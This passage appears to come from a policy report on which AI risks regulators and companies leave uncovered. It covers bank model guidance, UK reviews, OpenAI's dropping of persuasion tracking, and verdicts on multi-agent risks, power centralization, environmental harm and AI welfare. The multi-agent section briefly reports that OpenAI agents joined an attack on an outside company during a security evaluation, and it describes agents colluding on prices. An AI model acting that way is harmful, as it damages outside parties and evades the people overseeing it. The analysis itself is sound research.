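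The main federal guidance on the AI that banks use is now the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on April 17 with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced guidance from 2011. Neither version falls within the period covered by the 684 federal documents, which ended about three months before the new guidance was issued.

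The guidance describes sound practice for the complex quantitative models that banks use to make estimates. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, have independent experts challenge it, and keep comparing its outputs with what actually happens. These principles apply to traditional statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. They would normally cover a model that scores card payments for signs of fraud.

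The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not apply to a chatbot that advises customers or an agent that moves their money. The bank is supposed to use its general risk management to determine the right controls for such tools.

The guidance also isn't binding, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than \$30 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve says that a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for not following it, although supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance applies only indirectly to companies that sell models to banks. Banks should validate the models they buy, but may not receive the underlying code or data.

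The guidance doesn't fully cover harm to customers either. It defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, such as losses and bad decisions at the bank. A person who can't find out why a model rejected their loan application must rely on other law, mainly the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. The new principles apply to many of the same models, so it is hard to tell whether applicants have lost any protection.

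The guidance does well on timing because validation normally comes before use. It has little track record yet, and because it isn't binding, it won't produce enforcement cases of its own. The residual risk from generative AI and agents is unknown. The OCC says the regulators plan to request information on how banks use them.

Existing supervision may well be adequate for a large bank's fraud-scoring model, so a separate AI law could reasonably wait. It is too early to say the same of AI agents with access to customers' accounts, because the most relevant guidance excludes them.

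### Two official reviews in the UK

The UK reviewed its reliance on existing rules in finance twice in 2026 and reached different conclusions. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee found that regulators were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilizing markets. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that the committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to explain in detail, by the end of 2026, what its consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI. The committee also wanted regulators to test how firms would cope with market shocks caused by automated systems. SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026) reports that its concerns included opaque decisions, the exclusion of disadvantaged customers, more fraud, and unregulated financial advice from tools such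 as ChatGPT.

Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, published the second review, *The Mills Review*, on July 6 at the request of the regulator's board. The law firm HSF Kramer says the review concludes that the framework "remains fit for purpose". Mills is more guarded. He calls the FCA's focus on outcomes the "right basis" for further work, but thinks fully autonomous AI is unlikely to fit well with the current framework. He also says he helped build the Consumer Duty, so his doubts about the framework are stronger evidence than his praise.

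One of those doubts concerns the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that the FCA regulates and those it doesn't. In the FCA's research, a fifth of people said they were likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they set. If they get it from a general technology company, the rules for banks and advisers may not apply. Jonathan Herbst, a financial services lawyer quoted in Investment International's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, asks how the rules should adapt if consumers rely on a few such companies for financial decisions. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the FCA will review the perimeter within three to six months, between October 2026 and January 2027. The Consumer Duty will stay as it is, and so will the Senior Managers Regime, which makes executives personally accountable for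 what they oversee.

The review also concludes that supervising firms one at a time is no longer enough, because many of them depend on the same AI, as Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* explains. Suppose twenty lenders each use a model with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. The chance that all twenty fail in the same year is practically zero if the models fail independently, but 1% if the lenders all use the same model. A supervisor who inspects each lender separately would find the same 1% risk in both cases.

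Existing supervisors can act quickly without an AI law. After Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury urgently contacted the largest financial firms about cybersecurity, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services*. But they did so after the release, and contacting firms doesn't by itself make their systems secure.

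The Mills Review considers the changes AI could require in retail finance by 2030 and doesn't assess the AI that firms use today, so it offers little evidence on how well the FCA has enforced its existing rules when AI has harmed customers. It also doesn't address wholesale markets.

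## What can be learned from institutions that dropped a risk and gave their reasons?

When an institution publicly drops a risk and explains why, others can compare its reasons with what happens afterwards. Three decisions from 2025 allow this to different degrees. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its main safety framework, the UK government excluded bias and freedom of speech from its AI institute's work, and the U.S. government ordered a standards agency to remove misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk.

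### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the company's first policy for tracking dangerous abilities in its models. It covered four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomous action by models. Each had a scale from low to critical, so that OpenAI could see a threat growing before it became serious. A model would be rated critical for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest.

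The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on April 15, 2025, dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The last column of the table is a rough assessment of persuasion as of April 2025.

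| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | How persuasion compares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable path from advanced AI to severe harm | Easy to describe for fraud or election interference, harder for harm on the scale OpenAI requires |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Tests existed, but it was unclear how well they predicted harm outside the test |
| Severe | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Doubtful, partly because damage to democracy doesn't count unless it costs lives or money |
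| Net new | An outcome that was out of reach with the tools of 2021, at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker | Fraud and propaganda are old, but cheap personal conversations with millions of people are new |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once or that nobody can repair | Usually gradual, although a country can't easily rerun an election |

OpenAI says only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criterion they fail. The same sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, so severity is the most likely one, but a critic has to guess which claim to test.

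OpenAI was more specific about other changes in the same document. It tracks AI self-improvement because that risk is plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It moved nuclear and radiological risks to its "Research Categories", a list of risks it studies but doesn't yet track. It explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Persuasion isn't on that list either, though the list is meant for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm without meeting all five criteria.

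Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the change was a mistake, but an unnamed safety researcher found it reasonable and said that persuasion is hard to test before a model's release. The blogger thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that he had considered persuasion one of the best parts of the first framework because other companies' frameworks lacked it. He also wrote that defending only against dangers one can describe in detail is a doomed approach.

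### Who handles persuasion instead

OpenAI also argued that other measures deal with persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The framework itself adds OpenAI's work with an industry body that develops labels for the origin of digital content, and its support for state laws on such labels in Florida and California.

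These measures are named, so readers can check them. In the October 27, 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI reorganized the document a year later, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, but the blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these top-level principles did not change.

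However, a rule about model behavior is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its released models did not yet fully follow it, and that model behavior alone cannot prevent every harm. The rule also applies only to OpenAI's models, so a propagandist can switch to another company's model.

OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a report, dated October 8, 2026, on how the company disrupted AI-enabled "false front" operations. This is evidence that people at the company still investigate such operations, although a count of disrupted operations doesn't show how many went undetected.

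The labels are the weakest of the alternatives. The California bill that OpenAI linked to had already lapsed in 2024 without becoming law. Even a universal labeling scheme would mostly help against fake images and recordings, because a misleading argument can still convince someone who knows it came from a chatbot.

By the test for general mechanisms, OpenAI's alternatives reach its own customers, have a record of enforcement and leave an unknown amount of risk. They may be enough for ordinary misuse of ChatGPT. They offer little protection if persuasive ability spreads to models that OpenAI doesn't control, but tracking persuasion in OpenAI's framework wouldn't have helped much with that either.

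### Google DeepMind and the EU went the other way

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI's decision, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a threshold for models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations and probably cause severe harm. In July, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, had already singled out four risks for assessment: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

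OpenAI and the two institutions that disagreed with it each used their own definition of a serious risk, so the disagreement doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong. But Google's threshold weakens one possible defense of OpenAI, that nobody could say what a dangerous level of persuasion would look like. People may still be unable to measure that level reliably.

OpenAI signed the EU Code, and in May 2026 it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations in Europe and California. The new framework includes harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, with election interference and influence operations as examples. Its definition of systemic risk covers incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause \$1 billion in damage. That financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, so a risk could qualify under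 the new framework but not the older one without contradiction.

In the new framework, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. It sets no tiers for manipulation, calls its approach to that risk "exploratory", and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. A gap analysis would correctly count the document as mentioning manipulation, but OpenAI included it because of a legal requirement, and the mention didn't bring the kind of testing that the first framework had promised.

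OpenAI's reason has also changed. In 2025 it said that persuasion didn't meet its criteria, probably because the harm was too small. In 2026 it emphasized that tests before release are the wrong tool. The first reason concerns importance and the second is closer to tractability, so evidence against one may not count against the other. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, so the original decision still matters.

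### Does later evidence undermine OpenAI's reasons?

The most relevant new study is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford. In the study, AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is more informative because donors gave up money, whereas people can report a changed opinion without giving up anything.

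This is evidence that persuasion can be measured. It also makes the "net new" criterion easier to meet, since in 2021 nobody could have hired millions of people who argue better than debating champions. But it doesn't settle whether the harm would be severe, because study participants probably pay more attention than people who receive an unwanted message, and most attempts at manipulation compete with many others.

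As an invented example of a threefold advantage, suppose scams cost \$20 billion a year and more persuasive AI triples that. The additional loss would be \$40 billion a year, or \$200 billion after five years. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't specify a period over which to add up the damage, so this could count as severe or not. The losses would also accumulate gradually, and OpenAI could argue that banks and police would have time to respond. The harm would then fail the fifth criterion despite being so large.

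Expert opinion conflicts with OpenAI's judgment more directly. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study put the chance of catastrophe from false or misleading information at 12.8%. That estimate may be too high, for the reasons already given, and false information is only one part of persuasion. But OpenAI requires only a plausible threat model for severe harm, and it would be difficult to call a risk implausible if specialists give it even a 2% chance.

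Unlike the experts' scale, OpenAI's definition leaves out damage to democracy itself, so a model that helped someone steal a national election might never meet it. The choice of definition probably matters more than any new experiment. OpenAI's decision is at least defensible under its definition, so someone who thinks a stolen election is a severe harm in itself should object to the definition.

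This evidence is a good reason for OpenAI to reconsider tracking persuasion, though it doesn't prove that the company should resume. Under its framework, OpenAI reviews its tracked categories "periodically or when we learn significant new information". A study in which AI beats human experts at persuasion seems significant enough to prompt a review.

It isn't clear that such a review has happened. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised changes to the Preparedness Framework, but the reasons it gave concerned hacking, monitoring and model alignment, and it doesn't mention persuasion. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when it rated the company's newest model. The safety posts that OpenAI listed between October 7 and November 9 don't include a revised framework. Under the 2023 version,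 OpenAI would have had to rate each new model on the persuasion scale, so the question would have come up with every release, whereas now it comes up only if someone decides to raise it.

### The UK institute that left bias to others

The AI Security Institute, where some of the persuasion researchers work, narrowed its focus in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced its change of name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

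There is a good argument for leaving bias out of the institute's work. The institute is one of very few public bodies anywhere that can test advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. Britain already has regulators for discrimination, but no other British body could easily take over tests of whether a model helps people make pathogens. If staff time is limited, it makes sense to spend it on work nobody else can do. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, disagreed and said it was deeply concerned that the government had explicitly cut bias out.

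The argument depends on other bodies doing the work the institute gave up, and Kyle didn't name any in his announcement. For bias, two are easy to identify. The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces the Equality Act, which applies to discrimination by software as well as by people. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, which requires organizations to use personal data fairly.

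Both regulators have acted. In November 2024, shortly before the name change, the Information Commissioner's Office reported on audits of companies that sell AI recruitment tools. Some of these tools let employers filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and the office made almost 300 recommendations. In August 2025, the Equality and Human Rights Commission got permission to intervene in a court case about the London police's use of live facial recognition. It argued that the police policy was incompatible with the rights to privacy, freedom of expression and assembly.

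In these cases, the regulators dealt with organizations that sell or use a particular tool. Neither regulator is set up to test general-purpose models before release, as the institute does. Suppose a model consistently rates women's job applications slightly lower than men's, and 5,000 employers use it. A regulator could investigate the employers one at a time after complaints, but finding the problem once, in the model, would take much less work. The UK's general law on discrimination is therefore a fairly good reason for the institute to leave individual cases alone, but a weaker reason for it to stop testing models for bias.

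Responsibility for protecting freedom of speech is less clear. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to consider users' freedom of expression when they remove content. But no regulator clearly has the job of checking whether a chatbot refuses lawful requests or favors one political party. Some people would say none should, because a government body that judges the political balance of chatbots could itself threaten free speech.

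### When the dispute is about what counts as a risk

That objection is central to the American case. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the U.S. government told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The framework is voluntary guidance from 2023 that helps organizations find and manage the risks of their AI systems. Its recommendations include assessing the environmental impact of training a model and giving priority to diversity among the people who manage AI risks.

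The administration argued that government policy should not interfere with free speech, and that AI systems should pursue truth without a social agenda. It didn't claim that these problems were too small, too hard to reduce or already under control, which are the three grounds that can justify low priority. Its argument reflects a reasonable worry about who decides what is false. In early 2021, Facebook began removing claims that COVID-19 was man-made, then reversed that policy in May. If the government advises companies to reduce misinformation, they may suppress claims that later turn out to be respectable or even correct.

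Critics of the removal can reply that naming a risk in voluntary guidance is far from censorship. A chatbot that invents the dose of a medicine gives its user false information, regardless of anyone's views on content moderation. Data centers use electricity whether or not a government document mentions climate change. If the framework omits these subjects, a company may also stop checking for them, even if it has no political objection to checking.

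Part of this disagreement is factual. Researchers could ask companies whether the framework ever led them to suppress lawful speech, or compare how often firms assess energy use before and after a revision. If hardly any company had changed what users could say because of the framework, the free-speech argument for removing the references would be weaker. The rest of the disagreement is about values. Someone who believes the government should not manage misinformation would not change their mind on learning that misinformation causes twice as much harm as they thought.

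The instruction can also be read narrowly or broadly. It doesn't mention bias, and a company can test whether its model treats groups of people differently without having a diversity policy. NIST could remove the recommendation on workforce diversity and leave the guidance on harmful bias almost intact, or it could weaken both.

The main lesson for a gap analysis is that an institution can reduce its coverage of a risk without anyone finding that the risk has become smaller. When its leaders have said they object to the subject itself, a lack of coverage is weak evidence that the risk is unimportant. Earlier coverage calls for similar caution as evidence of importance, because a previous administration may have included the subject partly for political reasons.

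### What makes a recorded reason testable

A reason is testable if someone outside the institution could find out that it was wrong or no longer holds. For that, the institution has to state its criterion, name the body or measure that handles the risk instead, and say under what conditions it would review the decision. The institutions in the three cases did this to very different degrees.

| Decision | Stated criterion | Named alternative | Condition for review |
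|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and persuasion | Five criteria, but not which one persuasion fails | Behavior rules, usage limits, investigations, labeling of content | Periodic review, or significant new information |
| UK institute and bias | Serious risks with security implications | None in the announcement | None |
| U.S. framework and misinformation | Free speech and objectivity, with no measure of harm | None | None |

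The institution has to say how the particular risk fails a specific criterion. Critics could test a claim like "We don't track persuasion because we expect it to cause less than \$200 billion in damage over five years." If the institution says only that "persuasion doesn't fit our criteria," they have to argue with all five. If the institution names an alternative, people can ask whether it exists and does its job, as with the California bill. Otherwise, outsiders can look for suitable bodies themselves, but those bodies may not know that anyone is relying on them.

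OpenAI's condition for review is better than none, but it lets the company decide what is significant and when a period has ended. A stricter version might commit OpenAI to a public review by a fixed date, or within three months of an independent study in which AI clearly outperforms human experts at persuading people to part with money. The study by Hackenburg and colleagues would probably have triggered such a review in June 2026. The condition should depend on early signs, such as a new ability or a rise in attempted misuse, so that a review can start before thousands of people have died.

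OpenAI has a rule that when it accepts the remaining risk from a model under its legal framework, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. An institution could do the same whenever it drops a risk, usually in a sentence or two. Publishing the conditions would matter as much as writing them down, because other people may notice before the decision-makers do that the reasons no longer apply.

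## Are the least-covered AI risks neglected?

Multi-agent risks are probably neglected, at least in research and technical standards. Environmental harm can reasonably be left to energy and environmental law, without a separate AI program. There isn't enough evidence to judge whether power centralization, the devaluation of human effort and AI welfare are neglected or reasonably given low priority. These are the five least-covered subdomains in the full AGORA archive. In the federal documents, the bottom five include inequality instead of environmental harm.

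### A procedure for judging a gap

1. Confirm the gap in a wider set of documents, including state and local law, company policies and other countries' rules. Search for the subject under other names too.
2. Look for general mechanisms and estimate how much of the risk remains after they have acted.
3. Estimate the importance of the risk as a range, using people who know the subject.
4. Judge tractability for a named actor with a named budget.
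5. Look for a recorded reason. If an institution considered the risk and set it aside, check whether its reason still holds.
6. Label the risk neglected, justifiably deprioritized or undetermined, and write down the finding that would change the label.

The first two steps mostly involve reading, and they can end the inquiry early. If existing law has already reduced a risk to a tolerable level, nobody needs to survey experts about it. MIT Sloan describes a planned review of company documents that would help with the first step.

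The last step needs a benchmark, because a risk is neglected only in comparison with some other use of the same effort. The benchmark here is AI system security, the risk mentioned most often in the federal documents. The verdicts below are for a hypothetical U.S. federal agency that funds research and writes technical standards, and that could move \$10 million over two years from security to another risk. A risk is neglected if the money would probably do more good there than in security, and justifiably deprioritized if it would probably do less. It is undetermined if an essential estimate is missing or too uncertain to settle the comparison. In that case, it makes sense to fund work on that estimate before funding a full program.

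### Multi-agent risks

Only nine federal documents mention multi-agent risks, but specialists have studied them in some detail. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI agents can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude.

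Some general law applies to collusion. In 2024 the U.S. Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against RealPage, whose software recommends rents, alleging that it helped landlords avoid competing. But the law against price-fixing requires some kind of agreement. If two companies' pricing agents independently learn that neither gains from cutting prices, customers pay more even though nobody has agreed to anything.

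Ordinary security measures also help. One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues suggested that companies running the networks between agents could require authentication for every sensitive request. Another thought controls on individual systems could stop agents from coordinating cyberattacks, and that better transparency could deal with agents that invent their own languages.

These measures help less when every agent works as intended. Suppose a thousand trading agents each follow a sensible rule to sell when a price drops by 2%. A small dip could then set off a crash, even though nobody has hacked any of the agents and each would pass inspection.

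The importance of multi-agent risks is uncertain but not negligible. In the scenario with mitigations, only five risks kept a probability of catastrophe above 10%, and none fell below 5%. Multi-agent risks are not among the five, so their probability is between 5% and 10%. Saeri and colleagues got this estimate from a fairly large group of 109 experts who claimed knowledge of the subject. One expert worried that society may come to depend on millions of interacting agents and then be unable to switch them off to find a fault.

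Hung and colleagues argue that the risk may need attention sooner than its coverage implies, because experts agree that several sectors are highly vulnerable to it. They also point out that several laws took more than a year to pass, while OpenAI released GPT-5.1 less than 100 days after GPT-5.

Tractability is the strongest part of the case. O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers about the same sum and period as in the benchmark, and the researchers rated multi-agent research well above several important areas of security. They rated other areas of security higher than those, and few people rated any one area, but the comparison still favors moving some money to multi-agent research.

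No federal institution seems to have recorded a reason for not addressing multi-agent risks, so we conclude with moderate confidence that they are neglected. This conclusion covers research and standards but not legislation, because there is little evidence that a statute would achieve much before reliable tests exist.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents communicated with one another during a security evaluation and took part in an attack on an outside company. Treating this as proof that legislators should have acted years ago would be hindsight. If each of the 24 subdomains had a 10% chance of producing a dramatic incident in a given year, and the chances were independent, at least one incident would occur in 92% of years. Whichever risk it involved would look like the obvious omission. The verdict here doesn't depend on the incident, because Hammond and colleagues' report and both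 expert surveys date from 2025.

### Power centralization

Power centralization, with 21 federal mentions, is thinly covered in AI companies' safety policies too.

Experts put the probability of catastrophe from this risk at 18%, or 11% with mitigations. They also agreed that AI users are extremely vulnerable to it. But they had different harms in mind. One expert described large companies using their control of computing power, exclusive supply deals and patent suits to ruin smaller laboratories. The expert expected losses of \$100 million to \$10 billion, which is severe but not catastrophic on the survey's scale. Permanent authoritarian rule is at the other extreme. A government would need quite different measures to prevent each.

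Competition law is the main general mechanism for addressing the first kind of harm. It forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means, and it lets the government challenge mergers that would substantially reduce competition. It can apply to AI without a new statute. For example, a federal court order requiring Google to change how it distributes its search engine also restricted exclusive deals for its AI assistant.

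The same case shows how slow competition law can be. The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020, and the court ordered its remedies in September 2025. That is as long as the period the experts had to consider. The expert who described the threat to smaller laboratories also complained that antitrust is slow, and added that cost-effective mitigations tend to target safety instead of competition.

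Competition law also does little to restrain a company that grows powerful by building a better product, or a government that uses AI to control its citizens. Saeri and colleagues discuss a deeper problem. Power is spread out today partly because economies and states need people's work and consent. If AI replaces much of that work, strikes may no longer put pressure on anyone, and breaking one AI company into three wouldn't restore workers' bargaining power.

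Importance alone makes a fairly good case that the least-covered risks are neglected, as the earlier comparison with weapons and cyberattacks showed. If mentions measured effort and returns were logarithmic, power centralization would be neglected relative to weapons unless it were less than about 22% as tractable. The experts expected mitigations to remove a similar share of both risks, which doesn't suggest such a large difference in tractability.

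However, those estimates aren't tied to a budget, and the survey by O'Brien and colleagues produced no score for this risk. A research and standards agency also has few tools for reducing it. The \$10 million might do more at an antitrust agency, where it could pay for economists to examine AI mergers, but nobody has estimated how much that would reduce the risk.

Power centralization is therefore undetermined, although it is closer to neglected than the other two undetermined risks. A credible estimate for one specific measure, such as stricter merger review, could settle whether it is neglected. Given the 18% probability of catastrophe, such a study would be worth a small part of the \$10 million.

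### Environmental harm

The gap in environmental coverage is much smaller when rules outside AGORA are counted. AGORA leaves out many rules that apply to data centers because they never mention AI. Data centers need land, water, building permits and a lot of electricity, all of which American governments already regulate. Local officials control zoning, state commissions regulate electricity prices, and the Clean Air Act applies to gas turbines and backup generators. In 2026, some cities and counties were limiting new data centers or temporarily refusing to approve them.

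These general mechanisms apply unusually well to the company responsible, because it can't move a finished data center abroad or operate it anonymously. They can also apply before construction starts. Enforcement has been mixed, however. Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center for about a year before the county gave it an air permit.

Carbon emissions are the largest gap in regulation. The United States has no national cap or tax on them, so a data center can comply with every local rule and still use electricity from coal.

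Environmental harm is among the most important risks by estimated probability of catastrophe. With mitigations, the estimate is 12%, the same as for weapons and for dangerous capabilities. But it comes from only 34 experts, and it isn't clear whether all of them separated AI's contribution from other causes. One considered environmental damage already severe without AI. Another expected only minor or moderate harm from companies with efficient equipment and good environmental management.

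Whether AI's environmental damage counts as a catastrophe depends heavily on the definition. The environmental threshold is devastation on the scale of a continent, which data centers are very unlikely to cause by 2030. The financial threshold of \$100 billion is easier to reach. If AI causes 100 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions a year and each ton does \$200 of damage, five years of emissions would do \$100 billion of damage. At \$50 a ton, they would do \$25 billion. Most of that damage would happen after 2030, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a long time.

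Even if the harm is large, a separate AI program may not be a good way to reduce it. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether the electricity ran a chatbot or an aluminum smelter. If a rule stops data centers from buying coal power, the coal plant may sell its electricity to somebody else. A rule that makes the plant cleaner reduces the emissions from all the electricity it sells. The agency could usefully require standard reports of AI's energy use, but that needs little money and reduces emissions only if someone acts on the reports.

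Environmental harm can justifiably be given low priority as a separate AI risk because general energy and environmental measures can do more per dollar than AI-specific ones, though confidence in this judgment is fairly low. Someone who thinks governments do far too little about carbon emissions can still accept it, because it is only about where the effort should go. The U.S. government's objection to including climate change in its AI risk guidance doesn't support the judgment, because the objection wasn't a finding about harm.

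This conclusion would change if governments exempted data centers from the general rules. That could happen, since a July 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. If faster permitting led to weaker pollution limits, AI would create a problem that general law no longer handled.

### Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort

The devaluation of human effort, which 16 federal documents mention but none covers in detail, combines several worries. AI may reduce what people can earn from writing, art or programming, it may make the public value human skill less, and it may make culture more uniform.

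This mixture makes the expert ratings hard to use. According to 51 experts, the probability of catastrophe with mitigations is again between 5% and 10%, but they counted very different things. One included deaths in crashes involving self-driving features, reasoning that they devalue the driver's attention. The expert also counted unemployment among recent software graduates, which would fit equally well under inequality and job quality.

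It is also unclear when lost earnings harm society. An expert commenting on inequality pointed out that if a million software engineers on \$100,000 a year lost their jobs for one year, the loss would reach the \$100 billion threshold for catastrophe. If cheaper software saved customers \$150 billion, society as a whole would still gain \$50 billion, but the engineers would be no better off unless somebody compensated them. How much this matters depends on how one weighs large losses for a few people against small gains for many.

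Labor policy already deals with part of the problem. Unemployment insurance replaces some lost wages for a limited time, whatever caused the job loss. Unions can also negotiate limits on AI. For example, the contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI tools.

Copyright gives authors limited protection from competition with AI-generated text. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay \$1.5 billion to settle a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the judge had also ruled that training a model on books the company had bought was lawful, so the settlement compensated authors for how Anthropic obtained their books, not for competition from its models' text. There is even less protection against the cultural harms. Public arts funding can support human artists, but it was not designed to keep culture varied.

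There is almost no evidence on tractability. One expert thought that preventing devaluation would require an impossible change in society's values. That may be true of the public's respect for human skill, but it is too pessimistic about earnings, which governments already influence through taxes, benefits and labor law. With \$10 million, an agency could at least measure whether illustrators and translators are losing income compared with people in similar occupations that AI affects less, and whether published work is becoming more alike.

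It is undetermined whether the devaluation of human effort is neglected, mainly because the category covers risks too different for one answer. Moving job losses to the subdomain on inequality and judging the rest separately would help. The risk would count as neglected if studies then found both lasting losses that insurance and copyright leave uncompensated and a measure that reduces them at reasonable cost. Leaving the risk to labor policy would be justified if most affected workers soon found comparable work.

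### AI welfare

None of the 684 federal documents mentions AI welfare or rights, but some state laws do. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws denying legal personhood to AI. These laws don't address whether an AI system could suffer, which is a separate question. Corporations are legal persons even though they have no feelings. Dogs can suffer, and the law protects them from cruelty even though they aren't legal persons. No general law gives software similar protection.

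The survey provides no usable estimate of importance because its scale did not cover harm to AI systems. A better scale might not have helped much, given the experts' comments. One expert thought it more than 99.999% likely that the risk is nothing, but added that otherwise the suffering could exceed that of all factory farming in history by many orders of magnitude.

Taken literally, this makes the importance of AI welfare depend almost entirely on a guess. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 and the suffering would be a thousand times as bad as all factory farming so far, the expected harm is 1% of factory farming's. If the suffering would be a million times as bad, the expected harm is ten times factory farming's, and AI welfare might be the most important risk on the list. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two cases. Even so, another expert named the neglect of AI welfare as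 one of the three risks that concerned them most.

AI companies disagree as well. Anthropic announced a research program on model welfare in April 2025, and later that year it let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations. The company said it was highly uncertain whether its models have any moral status, but considered easy precautions worthwhile. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, called such research premature and dangerous in August 2025. He sees no evidence that current systems are conscious, and he fears that taking the idea seriously will strengthen users' delusions and emotional dependence and start a divisive campaign for AI rights.

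Suleyman objects that studying AI welfare is premature and that it is dangerous, and the two objections need separate answers. If it is only premature, a small program wastes a little money now but may save time later. If it is dangerous, even a cheap program could do more harm than good. Researchers could partly test the second objection by comparing what people believe about chatbots before and after they read about welfare research. The same concern is also a reason not to ignore the question, because a company that has never studied it can't give users much reason to believe that its chatbot has no feelings.

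The objection that study is premature is a recorded reason for low priority, but it would be more useful with a condition for review. For example, Suleyman could say which features of a future system would make study worthwhile.

Tractability is poor at the moment because there is no accepted test for consciousness in AI. With \$10 million, researchers could compare theories of consciousness and find out whether a model's statements about itself reflect anything happening inside it, but they might still be unable to say whether it can suffer. Whether AI welfare is neglected is therefore undetermined. The most useful result would be a test that people with opposing views accept in advance. Low priority would be justified if current and planned systems clearly failed it, but if some passed, the total absence of federal attention would look like a serious oversight.

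### Summary of the verdicts

The verdicts in this table are the author's, and none of the studies cited above endorses them. Each verdict assumes the choice about \$10 million described earlier.

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe with mitigations | General mechanisms | Tractability for \$10 million | Verdict | Finding that would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 5–10% | Partial: antitrust law and ordinary security | Good for research | Neglected (moderate confidence) | Security work already prevents much of the harm |
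| Power centralization | 11% | Partial and slow: competition law | Unknown | Undetermined, closest to neglected | An estimate of what one specific measure would achieve |
| Environmental harm | 12% | Strong on local effects, weak on carbon | Low for AI-specific measures | Justifiably deprioritized as a separate AI risk (fairly low confidence) | Governments exempt data centers from general rules |
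| Devaluation of human effort | 5–10% | Partial: unemployment insurance, unions, copyright | Unknown | Undetermined | Evidence of lasting, uncompensated losses and a measure that reduces them |
| AI welfare | No usable estimate | None | Poor without an accepted test | Undetermined | A test for consciousness that both sides accept |

### How one judgment can reverse a verdict

Whether multi-agent risks are neglected depends heavily on how much work on AI system security also protects against them. In an example with invented numbers, security has an importance of 100 and receives 100 units of effort, while multi-agent risks have an importance of 30 and receive 10 units. The tenfold difference in effort is a compromise between the 37-fold difference in mentions and the roughly fourfold difference in effort calculated earlier.

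Returns are logarithmic, and tractability is 1 for both risks. Let $s$ be the share of security work that also protects against multi-agent failures. The value of another unit of multi-agent work is then

$$m = \frac{30}{10 + 100s}$$

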